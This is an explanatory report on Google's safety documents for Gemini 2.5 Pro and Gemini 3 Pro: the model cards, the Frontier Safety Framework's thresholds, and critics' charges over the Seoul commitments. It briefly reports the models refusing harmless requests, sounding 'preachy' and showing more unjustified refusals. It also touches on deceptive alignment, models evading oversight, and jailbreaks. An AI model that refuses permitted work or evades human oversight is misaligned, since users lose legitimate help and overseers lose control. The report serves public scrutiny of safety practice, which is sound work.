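# The Gemini 3 Pro Safety Documents: What Google Published at Launch and How Outsiders Judged It

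## What Google had promised to publish about its models before 2025

Gemini is a family of general-purpose AI models developed by Google DeepMind, Google's AI division. Google sells access to the models and builds them into its own products. When it released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, it also published a model card, a short document describing the model and its safety results, and a separate report on severe risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Eight months earlier, it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without any safety documents, and critics accused it of breaking public promises. Outsiders have since judged Google's documents on whether they come out on time, include enough detail for anyone to check, and reach sound conclusions.

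Google made its promises in several documents that it signed or wrote between 2023 and early 2025. All of them are voluntary, and they are much more definite about testing models than about publishing the results.

### Model cards and the longer reports

The model card began inside Google. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained machine-learning model should attach a one- or two-page record. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google and the ninth was at the University of Toronto. They worried that serious faults kept surfacing only after people had started using a system. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and buyers had no document where they could have looked up that weakness. The paper appeared at a conference on fairness in computing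 in January 2019.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed that a card give a model's error rates separately for different groups of people, for instance by age or skin type, and for combinations of groups. The card would also name the developer, the intended uses, the uses to avoid and the data behind the tests. The paper included two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that flags toxic comments. It said that a card should not force anyone to reveal private information or proprietary training techniques, and that a developer might be unable to describe its training data.

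A card for a large language model has to cover much more than one for a smile detector. On its *Model Cards* page, Google describes its newer cards as technical documents for developers, with sections on intended use, limitations, risks and safety, and no fixed format. It treats the card as a summary and puts the detail in a technical report, a long paper in which a developer explains how it built and tested a model.

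Google often included model cards in its technical reports. In answers to the UK government in October 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) cited the model cards in its technical papers on PaLM and Gopher, two earlier language models. It added that it was working to "evolve" what it disclosed about its most advanced models, but gave no timetable. By February 2025, Google (2025) said it "regularly" published model cards and technical reports.

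The newest of these documents, the FSF report, gives one model's results under the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), Google DeepMind's own rules for testing its strongest models for severe risks. Google DeepMind now refers readers of its frontier safety page to these reports for the full results and to the model cards for a summary. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help build a biological weapon should therefore find Google's conclusion in the card and the tests behind it, as far as Google describes them, in the FSF report.

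### From the White House to Seoul

Google first formally promised to report on new models in July 2023, when it and six other companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration. The sixth, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to publish reports on all significant new public releases, including safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. It applied only to models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time and set no deadline. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the wording often vague and noted that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor what the companies did.

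The promises that mattered most in the later dispute came the following year. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists "Google / Google DeepMind" alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute, among others. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

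The commitments are voluntary and include no penalty for breaking them. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed them in the same press release but said they would "obviously" need other regulatory measures as well.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets only one deadline. Each company was to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The preamble also lists "current best practices" that the signatories agreed to follow, including public reporting on their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. This is the closest the text comes to promising a model card. Of the eight numbered commitments that follow, II to VI are mostly about setting thresholds for intolerable risk and keeping models below them, and the other three deal with testing and openness.

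Under commitment I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models at every stage, including before deployment. They "should" also consider, "as appropriate", the results of internal evaluations and of external ones, such as those by independent third parties, their home governments and other bodies those governments think suitable. Google's home government is the United States government, but the body known to have tested earlier Gemini models was the UK AI Safety Institute, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). The institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025.

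In Commitment VII, companies promise to tell the public how they carry out commitments I to VI, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share what they withhold from the public with "trusted actors", including their home governments, as appropriate. Each company decides for itself whether an exception applies, and outsiders can't tell whether it decided fairly because the company has withheld the information they would need to judge.

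Under Commitment VIII, companies agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the risks of their models. The words "if at all" allow a company to involve no outsiders, but not obviously to stay silent about whether it involved any. The campaign group PauseAI later based its case over Gemini 2.5 Pro on this point in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

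The commitments do not define deployment, though the duty in commitment I depends on the word. If a company opened a new model to anyone with a web browser but labeled it "experimental", most people would call that deployment. The company could reply that the real release comes later, when it sells the model to businesses with the usual guarantees, and the commitments do not settle the matter. Google makes a similar distinction in the second version of its safety framework, where the final sign-off for a dangerous model comes before "general availability". The term means a public release intended for production use, without significant restrictions on who may use the model or for what.

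The commitments also set no deadline for publishing anything about a particular model. Commitment I calls for risk assessment before deployment, but commitment VII, which covers publication, doesn't mention timing. A company could test a model before release and publish the results months afterward without contradicting the letter of either commitment, although it would be hard to call that transparent.

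The text also does not require companies to name their testers. Commitment VIII covers how outsiders take part, and it lists them by type. A report that Google (2025) filed in April 2025, under a separate code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies, is an example of what a company can disclose on those terms. It describes the testing of Gemini 1.5, an earlier model, in some detail without naming the testers. Google wrote that "external groups, including domain experts and a government body" had designed their own tests. Some had worked full-time and others one or two days a week; some probed the model by hand and others built automatic tests. It is also unclear whether commitment VIII calls for an explanation with every new model or just one general account.

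### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google published version 1.0 of its safety framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit where it signed the promise. Version 2.0 came out on 4 February 2025, shortly before the French summit that was the deadline for keeping it, and version 3.0 followed in September 2025. The basic reasoning is the same in the first two versions.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework starts from a threat model, an account of how a particular kind of person could use an AI system to do severe harm. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explains that researchers trace the main paths to such harm and then work out the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in it. That minimum is called a Critical Capability Level, or CCL. Without safeguards, a model that reaches a CCL may pose a heightened risk of severe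 harm.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 2.0, includes a CCL for weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help someone with few resources follow scientific procedures, so that their ability to cause mass casualties is substantially greater than it would be without generative AI. Testers call this extra help "uplift". A model reaches one of the CCLs for cyberattacks if it cuts the resources needed for a high-impact attack by roughly a factor of ten or more, compared with the AI tools of 2024.

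Google runs early warning evaluations so that it can start on safeguards before a model reaches a CCL. These tests use a lower mark, called the alert threshold, and the gap between it and the CCL is a safety buffer. Google tests only from time to time, and a model may improve between rounds through further training or better software around it. The alert threshold therefore has to be low enough that a model below it today will not reach the CCL before the next round. If progress speeds up, the same buffer gives Google less time, and Google can then either test more often or move the threshold.

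Suppose Google tests a hypothetical model, Larch, on twelve difficult hacking problems, with the alert threshold set at six. Larch solves seven, so it passes the alert threshold for the cyberattack CCL just described. Google's specialists then examine how close Larch is to the CCL itself. They set up a realistic attack on a simulated network, a job that takes a skilled team 100 working days with the AI tools of 2024. With Larch, it takes 60. That would really help an attacker, but the CCL requires a tenfold saving, to ten days or fewer, so Larch has not reached it.

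Google then decides on safeguards by drawing up a response plan, which one of its internal councils reviews and approves. For Larch, the plan might consist of more frequent testing and some early work on filters that block requests for help with hacking. If Larch had reached the CCL, version 2.0 would also have required Google to write a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an appropriate level, and a governance body inside the company would have had to accept it before general availability. These extra requirements do not apply to Larch because Google's own staff judge that 60 days is still a long way from ten. They may bring in outside evaluators, but the framework does not require them to.

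Version 2.0 was stricter than its predecessor in some respects. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind described its safety case process as more rigorous and said it now applied to every model that reaches a misuse CCL. The company also recommended a level of security against theft for each of these CCLs and added a first approach to "deceptive alignment", the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control.

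Elsewhere the wording became looser. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning. In version 2.0, it intended to test "regularly". Under version 1.0, if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before the safeguards were ready, Google would put development or deployment on hold, or take extra steps to make sure the model did not pass a CCL without safeguards. Under version 2.0, the response plan for a model whose risks existing safeguards may not cover "may involve" a hold.

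Neither version contains a promise to publish test results for each model. In 2024 Google DeepMind was still "exploring" whether to alert outside bodies when a model reached a threshold. Under the 2025 version, Google aims to inform "appropriate government authorities" if a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and it may consider telling other external organisations. Larch passed an alert threshold but did not reach a CCL, so these terms would not apply to it. Google could release it without telling anyone about the alert and still comply with its framework. Any duty to report the result publicly would have to come from the promises Google made at the White House and in Seoul.

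## Gemini 2.5 Pro: a model released before its safety documents, March to August 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a technical report or any results from tests under its Frontier Safety Framework. The launch post was about performance. Google wrote that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, noted that the post did not contain the word "safety".

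Within days, the newsletter Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by many accounts better than those models, so it might have been just as close, and nobody outside Google could find out. Google DeepMind had not replied to Transformer's request for comment by the time the newsletter published.

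### The "experimental" release

Google first responded on 2 April, when a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune magazine that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the documents were delayed because the release was "experimental". She added that Google had already run its safety tests. By TIME's later account of the explanation, Google releases an experimental model in a limited way, collects feedback and improves the model, then publishes the model card when it launches the model for production.

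That would be reasonable for a small trial, but days before Doshi spoke, according to TIME, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. Google wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

Google does not seem to have improved the model before publishing its model card. The card it eventually published was for "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", but the benchmark scores came from the experimental version of 25 March, which had been released without a card. Google explained in a footnote to a later edition that it had renamed the Preview "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)", so the two were the same model.

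Nolan and Kahn of Fortune also asked whether Google had submitted the model for testing to UK AISI or its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute. The spokesperson's statement did not address the question. Google had still not published a model card when their article came out on 9 April, a week after they received the statement. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told them that nobody would accept a car or a plane whose makers planned to look into safety after it went on sale.

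### The first card and Kevin Bankston's criticism

Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Fortune described it as six pages long and TIME as eight; the file has a cover and seven numbered pages. One of those pages is a table comparing Gemini's benchmark scores with those of five rival models. The safety material takes up less than two pages.

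Its only safety numbers are five percentages from automated tests that compare the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Pro broke Google's content rules was 3.6 percentage points lower in text conversations and 4.2 points lower for prompts with images. Google did not give the underlying rates, so readers could not tell whether violations had fallen from 40% to 36% or from 5% to 1%. The main safety limitations Google listed were that the model sometimes refused harmless requests and could sound "preachy" when it did.

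The card contained almost nothing about severe risks. Google listed Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among the kinds of testing it had done, but gave no results to show whether the model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. It said only that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The card did not mention testing by anyone outside the company.

Kevin Bankston, a senior adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this "meager documentation". In a thread on X, he described "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported two explanations he offered for the missing results. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or even by the time he commented. Or it might have finished them and adopted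 a new policy of withholding the results until the model reached all Google users.

The second explanation does not fit the dates well. Google had opened the model to its free users by early April, and it published results on 28 April, while the model was still a preview. The first explanation is harder to rule out, because none of the documents give the dates of the tests. A third possibility, which Bankston did not raise, at least in Fortune's account, is that Google had done the tests but was late in writing them up.

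Google had told Fortune that it would publish its fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston also worried that this might leave later, fine-tuned versions, which can behave quite differently from the original model, without published results of their own. A Google spokesperson called the broader charge, that the company had broken its commitments, "inaccurate".

OpenAI and Meta drew similar complaints that spring. Critics faulted OpenAI for publishing its Deep Research safety report weeks late and for planning none for GPT-4.1, and Meta for including little detail in its Llama 4 model card.

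### What Google added in late April and June

Google published the severe-risk results on 28 April, when it replaced the card with a 17-page version. It revised the card again on 9 May to cover Preview 05-06, an updated model it had just released. This later edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is much more useful than the first. For each CCL, it describes the tests and gives a verdict.

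Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any CCL but had passed the alert threshold for one, the CCL for help with high-impact cyberattacks. This put it in the same position as the hypothetical Larch. Google thought a revised model might reach the CCL "in the next few months", and said it was speeding up work on safeguards and would test more often. Google deserves some credit for telling the public about the alert, since it did not have to, but millions of people had been using the model for weeks by then.

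The card does not make clear whether Google knew about the alert when it released the model. In it, Google wrote that its evaluations of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL. By the logic of the safety buffer, Google could have released 2.5 Pro based on the 2.0 results and tested the new model afterward. But in the first card, Google wrote that it had held its evaluations "prior to release" and listed the framework tests among them, which suggests that it tested 2.5 Pro before releasing it. The May edition omits that phrase from the same passage, which could be ordinary editing. A date beside each test would have shown whether Google ran it before the release.

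The reported safety results also changed between editions of the model card. The first card said the March model improved on an older model by 3.6 points on text safety and 4.2 points on image safety. The May card put the same model's improvements over that older model at 7.0 and 0.8 points. Google explained that it had switched to new and better automated tests, and warned readers not to compare the figures. That explanation is fair, but it also means that readers who relied on the first card's image result in April were relying on a figure that Google's better tests later cut by four-fifths.

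The May edition partly addresses Bankston's worry about later versions. Google reported on Preview 05-06 separately and, because of the alert, repeated some of the cyber tests. It ran no new framework tests for weapons, AI research or deceptive alignment, and reasoned from the March model's results instead.

Google published its long technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), on 17 June, twelve weeks after the release. It covers the whole model family and is the most detailed of the three documents on severe risks. In the cyber tests, for example, Google gave the model 48 hacking challenges that required skills used in real attacks, such as scouting a target or staying hidden. The model made dozens of attempts at each challenge, and Google counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, which are set at the level of an experienced professional.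 The May card had reported 4 of 12 for the March model. Google called the new score "surprisingly high". It did not publish the score that triggers the alert, so outsiders could see that the model had passed the threshold but not by how much.

Google's own experts asked the model open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and judged some of the answers precise enough to be "potentially actionable". But they concluded that the model still could not reliably guide someone through all of the hardest steps. For chemical weapons, Google itself ran only multiple-choice tests and left the open-ended questioning to outside testers.

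The report devotes about two and a half pages to those testers. Google described them as civil society and commercial organisations that designed their own tests and were paid for their time. One group had experts play attackers planning a mission, and found the model's chemical and biological advice too broad and high-level to help them. Google did not name the groups, but said they had tested Preview 05-06, not the final model. The report does not describe any outside testing of the version that Google released to the public in March.

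### The lawmakers' letter

In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the campaign group PauseAI accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments and called a protest for 30 June. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes the event, held outside Google DeepMind's London office, as the group's biggest yet. PauseAI volunteers also wrote to their members of parliament, asking them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive.

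PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) came out on 29 August with the signatures of 60 parliamentarians, a number that later grew to 63. They came from more than ten parties. Some sat in the House of Commons or the House of Lords, and others in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Among them were Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. They called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and asked Google DeepMind for three things:

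- a definition of "deployment" under which a model counts as deployed once the public can use it
- a timeline for publishing safety reports on all future models
- for each release, the names of the government agencies and independent groups that tested the model, and the dates of their testing

The letter should have been more careful about the facts. The signatories complained that "only a minimal 'model card'" had appeared a month after the release, which describes the 16 April card reasonably well. By the end of August, however, Google had also published the 17-page card and the technical report with its pages on outside testing, and the signatories mentioned neither. Their demand for names and dates still made sense, because the longer documents lacked them too.

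Google DeepMind told both magazines that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. The statement quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) also said that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception.

A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and a group of outside experts that included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Fortune had asked for this information in April. The spokesperson also said that UK AISI had received the model only after its public release on 25 March. TIME did not report when the other three had received it.

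Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that other companies appeared to have broken their promises too, and that his group had focused on Google because it was nearby. Elon Musk's xAI still had not published a safety report for Grok 4, which it released in July. Miller wanted "real regulation" instead of company pledges. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI.

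### Did Google break the Seoul commitments?

In its clause-by-clause case, PauseAI accuses Google of violating the spirit of commitment I, under which companies assess a model's risks before deploying it, because the first safety report came almost a month after release and did not mention external testing. This argument is weak because commitment I covers doing the assessment, not publishing it. Google says it tested the model before release, and nobody has shown otherwise. The delay might mean the testing was late or thin, but it is poor evidence by itself.

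A better argument rests on what Google told TIME. Under commitment I, companies "should" also consider the results of outside evaluations, and Google could not have considered UK AISI's results on 25 March because UK AISI did not yet have the model. The technical report suggests that the other testers did not have it either, since it describes their work only on the May version. One of them could have had the March model early, but Google has not said so. The timing matters for chemical weapons because, if the outside testers started after the release, the public may have had the model before anyone had asked it open-ended questions on the subject. No published document describes anyone doing so before the release.

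Google can still defend itself by pointing to the words "as appropriate", which let each company judge when outside results are needed. UK AISI is also not part of Google's home government. It is not known whether any American agency tested the model, because Google did not answer when Fortune asked in April and did not name one to TIME in August.

The rest of the argument over commitment I depends on what "deployment" means, which the commitments don't define. If Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, it did so without UK AISI's results and probably without anyone else's. If it deployed the model in June, when 2.5 Pro became generally available, the framework results and at least some of the outside testing came first, and Google complied comfortably. The June reading is possible, but it is a bad one. Models are tested before deployment because somebody might misuse them. A person looking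 for help with a weapon needs access to the model, not a finished product, and anyone could get that access free of charge in the spring.

Google's position is stronger on the timing of the reports, because neither the Seoul promise to report on new models nor the White House one included a deadline. The "experimental" label does not help Google with the White House promise, which covers public releases and does not mention deployment.

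Most people who heard those promises would have expected the reports at launch, when they are most useful. Google could have corrected that impression by announcing in advance that it would publish within, say, two months, and it could have made a decent case for the delay. A launch-day deadline might lead a company to rush its evaluations or pull its safety staff away from more important work. Some people who care about AI risk also think public release is the wrong moment to focus on, because they expect most of the danger to come from models that companies use internally. These arguments support making a different promise, but they do not explain why Google left people to discover the delay for themselves.

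PauseAI's strongest charge is that Google "explicitly violated" commitment VIII, under which companies explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their models. The group says Google did not state whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked. This charge does not depend on what "deployment" means.

Google's documents partly answer the charge. The June report explains at some length how outside groups work with the company. It also states, in a sentence PauseAI seems to have missed, that when a new model is a significant improvement, Google engages independent groups "including domain experts and a government body". But that sentence describes Google's general practice, and the pages on Gemini 2.5 Pro's own testers mention only civil society and commercial organisations. A careful reader in June could have guessed that a government had tested the model, but could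 not have known which one or when.

So "explicitly violated" is probably too strong, given how loosely commitment VIII is worded. But the commitment does require some explanation, and for the first month Google gave none for this model, even to reporters who asked directly. The words "if at all" would have allowed Google to reply that no government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. That answer was true of UK AISI, and Google gave it five months later to a magazine that was about to publish the lawmakers' complaint.

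## Launch day, 18 November 2025: what was published, when, and what the model card says

On 22 September 2025, less than four weeks after the lawmakers' letter, Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the rules it used to judge Gemini 3 Pro two months later. Version 3.0 changes what counts as a dangerous model, but it doesn't include the definition of deployment or the timeline for safety reports that the lawmakers had asked for.

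### Version 3.0 of the framework

The biggest change is in the wording of the CCLs. Version 2.0 defined the weapons and cyberattack CCLs mainly by what a model could help someone do, while version 3.0 defines them by how much harm would follow. A model reaches the weapons CCL if its uplift to people with low to medium resources would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is roughly the damage an event would do multiplied by the chance that it happens. The cyberattack CCL changed in the same way and no longer includes the tenfold saving in resources.

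Larch, the hypothetical model, cut a 100-day attack to 60 days. Under version 2.0, Google's specialists could compare those 60 days with the 10 days that the CCL required. Under version 3.0, they would have to estimate how many more groups would attempt the attack because it was shorter, how often those groups would succeed and how much damage they would do.

That is closer to what people worry about, since a large saving on an attack nobody wants to carry out matters less than a small saving on a common one. It is also much harder for outsiders to check. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls its harm estimates for weapons scenarios "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

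Google presents the change as an improvement in accuracy. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that they had sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. But sharper definitions can also make a threshold harder to reach. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had passed the weapons alert threshold under the old rules, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed below it under the new ones. Google mentions the new calibration when it reports that result.

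Version 3.0 also adds a CCL for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in certain high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. The framework does not list the situations. Google calls this CCL "exploratory" and warns that it may change considerably, because there has been little research on manipulation as a severe risk.

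The framework is looser on misalignment, the risk that a model itself works against human control, than on weapons. Under the framework, Google cannot release a model that reaches the weapons CCL until an internal body has accepted a safety case. For misalignment, the framework keeps two levels of "instrumental reasoning", based on how well a model understands its own situation and can evade oversight. But Google labels that part "illustrative only" and sets no conditions for accepting the risk. The framework suggests monitoring the written reasoning of a model that reaches either level, but does not require any action.

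The firmer rules on losing control of AI are now tied to the critical capability levels (CCLs) for AI research, which cover models that could greatly speed up or automate AI development. For these models, Google now wants a safety case before large-scale internal use as well as before release.

A smaller edit is directly relevant to the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Version 2.0 placed the final sign-off for a dangerous model before "general availability", so a long public trial could come first. Version 3.0 moved the sign-off to before any "external deployment". Google does not define that phrase either, but a free public preview would almost certainly count.

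The edit applies only to sign-off. Version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework still does not commit Google to publishing test results for each model, and under its terms the severe risk from a model that reaches no Critical Capability Level is automatically considered acceptable. Google could therefore have released Gemini 3 Pro without a Frontier Safety Framework report and still complied with the framework.

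### The order of events on 18 November

On the morning of 18 November, before Google released the model, people found its model card at a public Google address. Google soon took the card down, but people had already copied it. One mirror of Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is marked 13:16 Central European Time (7:16 a.m. in New York), with a note that Google had published the file and then "yanked" it. In the Hacker News thread *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), a reader pointed out that the file's title included the day's date and "v2". The card listed Google Antigravity, a coding platform Google had not yet announced, as one of the places to use the model, and other readers wondered what it was.

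BGR's *Gemini 3 Pro Benchmark Scores Leaked Before Launch* treated the leak as a story about performance, as did most people who shared the file. In the Bluesky thread *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (2025), Tim Kellogg copied out the benchmark scores after the file's address had stopped working. He found an archived copy about an hour later. Roughly an hour after that, he posted signs that the model was live, then a link to Google's announcement.

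*A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced the model and covered safety in a short section near the end. It called Gemini 3 Google's "most secure model yet" and said the model had been through the company's most comprehensive safety evaluations so far. It also said that outside bodies, including UK AISI, Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, had received early access or made independent assessments. Google held back Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer, to allow more time for safety testing.

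The FSF report was public on 18 November, although its cover is dated only "November 2025". The best evidence is an article in the technology publication The Stack, which described Antigravity as released "today" and so dates from launch day. The article links to the FSF report and quotes several passages from it, including a sentence about the model's reasoning scores. The withdrawn copy of the model card already referred readers to the report, so Google had evidently planned to publish the two together.

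Google's list of model cards also dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to 18 November, but the file now on Google's site differs slightly from the launch-day text. It includes statements that safety tests in Deep Think mode gave results consistent with the original ones. Those statements are missing from the withdrawn copy, and Google was still testing Deep Think on launch day, so it must have added them later without changing the date on the card or in the list. When Google revised the 2.5 Pro card in May, it put the update date on the cover.

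The safety figures are the same in both copies, so little harm came of it, but a few phrases differ. The withdrawn copy says the manipulation results "did not near" the alert threshold, whereas the current card says the model "does not reach" it. The FSF report uses both phrases, which suggests that the finding did not change.

### How the delays compare

The table counts the days from each model's public release.

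| What Google made public | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | 22 days | 0 days |
| First mention of external testers | 34 days | 0 days |
| Detailed results on severe risks | 34 days | 0 days |
| Names of external testers | 157 days | 0 days |

The dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro come mostly from TIME and PauseAI's timeline. Day 34 was 28 April, when the 17-page card first mentioned third-party testers, and day 157 was 29 August, when TIME published some of their names. If the detailed results are instead dated to the long technical report in June, the second 34 becomes 84.

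Google did everything its critics could have asked for on timing. The last row of the table is a little generous to Google, because the outside testers' names appear only in the launch post, where "and more" shows that the list is incomplete. The FSF report refers to "third party evaluator(s)", and the model card does not mention outside testing.

Google published the model card at launch, though it could have cited the model's preview status as a reason to delay. In the spring it had said that the card for an "experimental" model could wait for the production launch, and both the launch post and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro*, a page for business customers, described Gemini 3 Pro as a preview. Google put the model into the Gemini app, which had more than 650 million monthly users, and into Search, which had never before received a new Gemini model on its first day.

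Google might never have published the documents if it had waited for a production launch. Google Cloud lists only a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google discontinued on 26 March 2026.

### What the model card contains

The card is eight pages long, one of which is a table of benchmark scores. Google writes at the top that the card includes "more essential information" than previous cards, which is true of some parts.

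The technical description is brief. Gemini 3 Pro accepts text, images, audio and video, up to about a million tokens at once (a token is a word or a piece of one), and replies in text. It is a "sparse mixture-of-experts" model, which means that the network contains many smaller parts, called experts, and learns to send each token to only a few of them. This allows the model to be very large without running all of it for every token. Google attributes much of the improvement over earlier models to changes in the architecture but does not describe those changes or give the model's size.

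Google also states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modified version of an earlier model. That matters for safety because in May Google skipped most of the severe-risk tests on an updated 2.5 Pro, citing the results for the March version. That argument is much weaker for a new model, and Google says it ran its full set of tests on Gemini 3 Pro.

The section on training data has improved the most. In the May card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had listed the kinds of material it used, such as web documents, code and video. The Gemini 3 Pro card also says where the data came from:

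- public datasets that anyone can download
- material that Google's crawlers collected
- data under commercial licenses
- data from users of Google's products, including their conversations with the model, subject to Google's terms and the users' settings
- data that Google acquires or produces in its business, or gets from its staff
- synthetic data, which other AI systems generated

Google gives no amounts for any of these, so user data could be a trace or a large share of the total. Google says it respects robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should avoid, and that it filters out duplicates and harmful material such as child sexual abuse imagery.

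Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) covers limitations comparatively briefly, listing hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact), occasional slowness, and knowledge that stops in January 2025. The 2.5 Pro card also mentioned weaknesses in causal understanding and complex logical deduction. Google may well think the new model has overcome these weaknesses, but it doesn't say so.

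Google's advice to business customers is more useful. Its Google Cloud page warns that the model "may occasionally guess when information is missing" and may put a satisfying answer ahead of strict instructions. It also says Gemini 3 Pro sometimes misreads dense charts and tables. A developer deciding whether to trust the model with insurance claims, for example, would want to know all of this and would naturally look for it in the model card.

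Google names two main safety risks. One is jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Google says Gemini 3 Pro resists them better than 2.5 Pro but calls the problem unsolved. The other is "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations". Google does not explain what degrades, though the phrase's place in the safety section suggests that the model may follow its rules less reliably as a conversation goes on. Google gives no figures for either risk. Its list of safeguards matches the one in the May card for 2.5 Pro word for word.

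In the 2.5 Pro card from May, Google also named its Responsibility and Safety Council as the body that made the release decisions, and promised a detailed technical report for each model family. The Gemini 3 Pro card mentions "Ethics & Safety Reviews" before release but doesn't say who carried them out, and it contains no promise of a technical report.

The model card covers severe risks in a one-page summary of the Frontier Safety Framework report. Google found that the model had reached no critical capability level but had passed one alert threshold, for cyberattacks.

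### The content safety table

The more everyday safety results are in a table of five automated tests. These check how the model refuses requests and whether it produces content that Google's rules forbid, including hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, encouragement of suicide, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Google gives only the difference between Gemini 3 Pro's results and Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The last column below is an interpretation.

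| Test | Change from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Text to text safety | -10.4% | Better: fewer forbidden answers |
| Multilingual safety | +0.2% (non-egregious) | Very slightly worse |
| Image to text safety | +3.1% (non-egregious) | Worse: more forbidden answers about images |
| Tone | +7.9% | Better: more objective refusals |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7% (non-egregious) | Worse: more refusals of acceptable requests |

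The signs are confusing because a minus is good in the first three rows and a plus is good in the fourth. In the May card for 2.5 Pro, Google explained that a lower safety figure meant fewer violations. It left that sentence out of the new card and kept only the explanation for tone. Google says it marks improvements in green and regressions in red, but the colors don't appear in a plain-text copy.

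Gemini 3 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the text safety test but worse on the other two safety tests. Google's summary that it "outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro across both safety and tone" therefore depends on giving the text test the most weight. That is reasonable because most people use chatbots through text, but "across" overstates the results.

Google describes the figures as absolute changes, which means percentage points. If the first row measures the share of answers that broke the rules, then Gemini 2.5 Pro must have broken them on at least 10.4% of the test prompts, or its rate could not have fallen that far. Beyond that, readers are left guessing, as they were with the 2.5 Pro cards. (Companies usually pick prompts like these to provoke bad answers, so even a high rate would not mean that ordinary users often see them.)

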